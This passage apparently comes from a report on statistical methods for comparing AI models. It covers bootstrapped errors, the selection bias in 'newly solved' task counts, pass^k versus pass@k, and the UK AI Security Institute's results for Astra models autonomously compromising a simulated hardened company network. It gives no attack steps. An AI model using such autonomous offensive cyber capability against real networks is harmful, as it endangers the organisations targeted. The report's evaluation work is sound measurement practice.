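Because both models attempt the same tasks, evaluators should calculate the difference on each task before averaging, which cancels out much of the variation in difficulty. In Milletarì and Kundu's comparison of a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning, the average success rate on 104 banking tasks rose by 14.5 points, with a standard error of 1.2. Run-to-run noise alone would produce about that much error with 20 runs per task, so the figure applies only to those 104 tasks. The error for banking tasks in general would be larger, because the success rate rose on 69 of the 104 and fell on 28.

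Across all five business areas, the success rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Many of these changes are noise. Milletarì and Kundu calculated an approximate 95% interval for the change on each task, and it excluded zero on 164 of the 507. If training had made no difference, the interval would have excluded zero on about 25. On 35 tasks, neither model succeeded at all.

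Evaluators can estimate the error in any of these measures by resampling. They draw 400 tasks at random from the original 400, allowing repeats and keeping both models' results for each task together, then recalculate the measure. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the margin of error. If a program generated many tasks from each template, evaluators should draw templates at random and include all the tasks from each one, since near-copies of a task add little new information.

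### The selection trap

A common way to look for expansion is to count the tasks that the trained model solves but the base model never solved. This count can be large even when training has had no effect.

Suppose the base model has a true success rate of 0.5% on each of 100 tasks. It has a 28% chance of failing all 256 attempts at a given task (0.995^256), so about 28 tasks will look unsolvable. If the evaluators give the same model another 256 attempts at each of those 28 tasks, it has a 72% chance of solving each one at least once, so it will solve about 20. If they had instead run a trained model with the same success rates, they would have reported about 20 newly solved tasks.

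The error comes from using the same run to choose the tasks and to measure the base model. Tasks end up in the "unsolved" group partly because of chance failures in that run, which usually won't repeat in another.

The remedy is to run the base model twice. Evaluators use the first run to identify the unsolved tasks, then compare the trained model with the second run on those tasks. If the trained model solves 45 of 100 of these tasks and the base model solves 30 on its second run, the evidence supports a gain of about 15 tasks, not 45.

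The same mistake can exaggerate losses. If evaluators choose tasks that the base model solved at least once, its score on them is automatically 100%, and any other run will look worse. In the example above, the second run would fail on about 20 of the 72 tasks that the first run solved. Zhou avoided this in the study of boundary problems by sorting the problems with one set of base-model attempts and measuring pass@256 with another.

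### Reading a before-and-after table

The company can now sort its 400 tasks by success rate, as in the table below, which uses invented numbers. Each row is a group of tasks that fell into the same success-rate band in the base model's first run. The main number in each cell is how many of those tasks fell into the column's band for the trained model. The number in brackets is how many fell into it when the evaluators ran the unchanged base model again.

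| Base model, first run | No successes | Under 10% | 10% to under 90% | 90% or more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No successes | 70 (78) | 14 (22) | 12 (0) | 4 (0) | 100 |
| Under 10% | 18 (21) | 22 (57) | 28 (2) | 12 (0) | 80 |
| 10% to under 90% | 2 (0) | 6 (2) | 52 (136) | 80 (2) | 140 |
| 90% or more | 0 (0) | 1 (0) | 5 (2) | 74 (78) | 80 |
| **Total** | 90 (99) | 43 (81) | 97 (140) | 170 (80) | 400 |

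The top row contains the evidence for expansion. After training, 16 tasks went from no successes to a success rate of at least 10%, and none did so when the base model ran again. The 14 tasks that went from no successes to a rate under 10% are not evidence of expansion, since 22 tasks did the same without training.

Sharpening is clearest in the third row, where 80 tasks rose from the middle band to 90% or more, compared with two in the rerun. Another 40 tasks started with rare successes and rose to at least 10%. The company defines these as sharpening because the base model could already solve them within 256 attempts. Someone who needs a success rate of 10% could reasonably call them expansion.

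The 18 tasks that went from rare successes to none after training are weak evidence of the erased solutions that Zhou described, because 21 tasks did the same in the rerun. Real losses are more likely among tasks that the base model solved in at least 10% of attempts. Fourteen of these fell to a lower band after training, compared with four in the rerun.

Coverage alone would not have shown most of this. The base model solved 300 tasks at least once in its first run, and the trained model solved 310, a gain of only 2.5 percentage points.

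The evaluators can then focus further testing on the 16 tasks. With 3,000 new base-model attempts at each, or 48,000 in total, they could check whether the original success rates were below 0.1%. They should also check which families the 16 tasks belong to. If 13 come from practised families and three from the others, most of the new ability is in the kinds of work the company trained the model to do.

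### Choosing the measure for the use

For unattended work, evaluators should report pass^k, with k set to the number of times the model will do the task before anyone checks. Suppose an agent updates a database every night and a person reviews the updates after 20 nights. For a 90% chance that all 20 are correct, the agent needs a success rate of about 99.5% per update. Showing that rate with 95% confidence takes about 570 trials with no failures, by the same reasoning that gives the limits for a run of failures. If the agent gets a random mix of jobs, the chance that the next 20 all succeed is the average success rate raised to the 20th power, so evaluators can calculate it from the average over a fair sample of jobs.

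Pass@k suits work where a user can easily check the results and retry. The right k is the number of attempts the user would be willing to run and check. Pass@256 is of little use to a programmer who would give up after ten tries.

Testing a model against a safety threshold requires measuring elicited performance, because these thresholds usually concern what a model can do under favourable conditions. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity is to devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. This criterion sets no minimum success rate. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI announced that preliminary results were too strong to rule out the Critical level. Ruling out a level requires a serious attempt at elicitation, followed by enough failures to put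 a low upper bound on the success rate.

A safety claim should also state the token budget, since a model that runs out of tokens may fail a task that it could have finished with a larger allowance. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. The estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

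### The UK AI Security Institute's test of two Astra models

In December 2026, AISI published results that show how to read a test with few runs. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Three OpenAI models tried to compromise it without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the outcomes and costs:

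| Model | Successful runs | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on this network, so its success rate is above 78%, with 95% confidence. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, which gives a lower limit of 76%. Its twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Leaving that run out is reasonable if the model didn't cause the fault. Counting it as a failure would reduce the lower limit to 66%.

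These limits apply only to this network. In Milletarì and Kundu's terms, AISI tested many runs of one task, and more runs would not show how success varies from one company's network to another.

In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed an easier simulated network in three of ten attempts, averaging 22 of the network's 32 steps. At that rate, it would succeed three times in a row only 2.7% of the time. It could do the task, but not dependably, whereas the Astra models were dependable on a harder network.

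Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models, but the results don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was completely unable to do the task. Twelve failures, for example, would leave a success rate of up to 22% possible. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 failures, which would cost around $50,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price. The test also can't show which change made the difference, because it compares finished models rather than one model before and after a single training step.

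Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, so success rates can't separate them, but a cost limit would. With a limit of $200 per attempt, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would have finished, compared with fewer than half of GPT-6 Astra's.

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which is appropriate for measuring what they are able to do. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use. EconoTimes reports that the simulated network was also smaller than a typical company's and had no security team on duty, and that a configuration error gave the models more internal access than AISI intended. The models might succeed less often against an active defence or with only the intended access, but measuring the difference would require new runs under those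 conditions.
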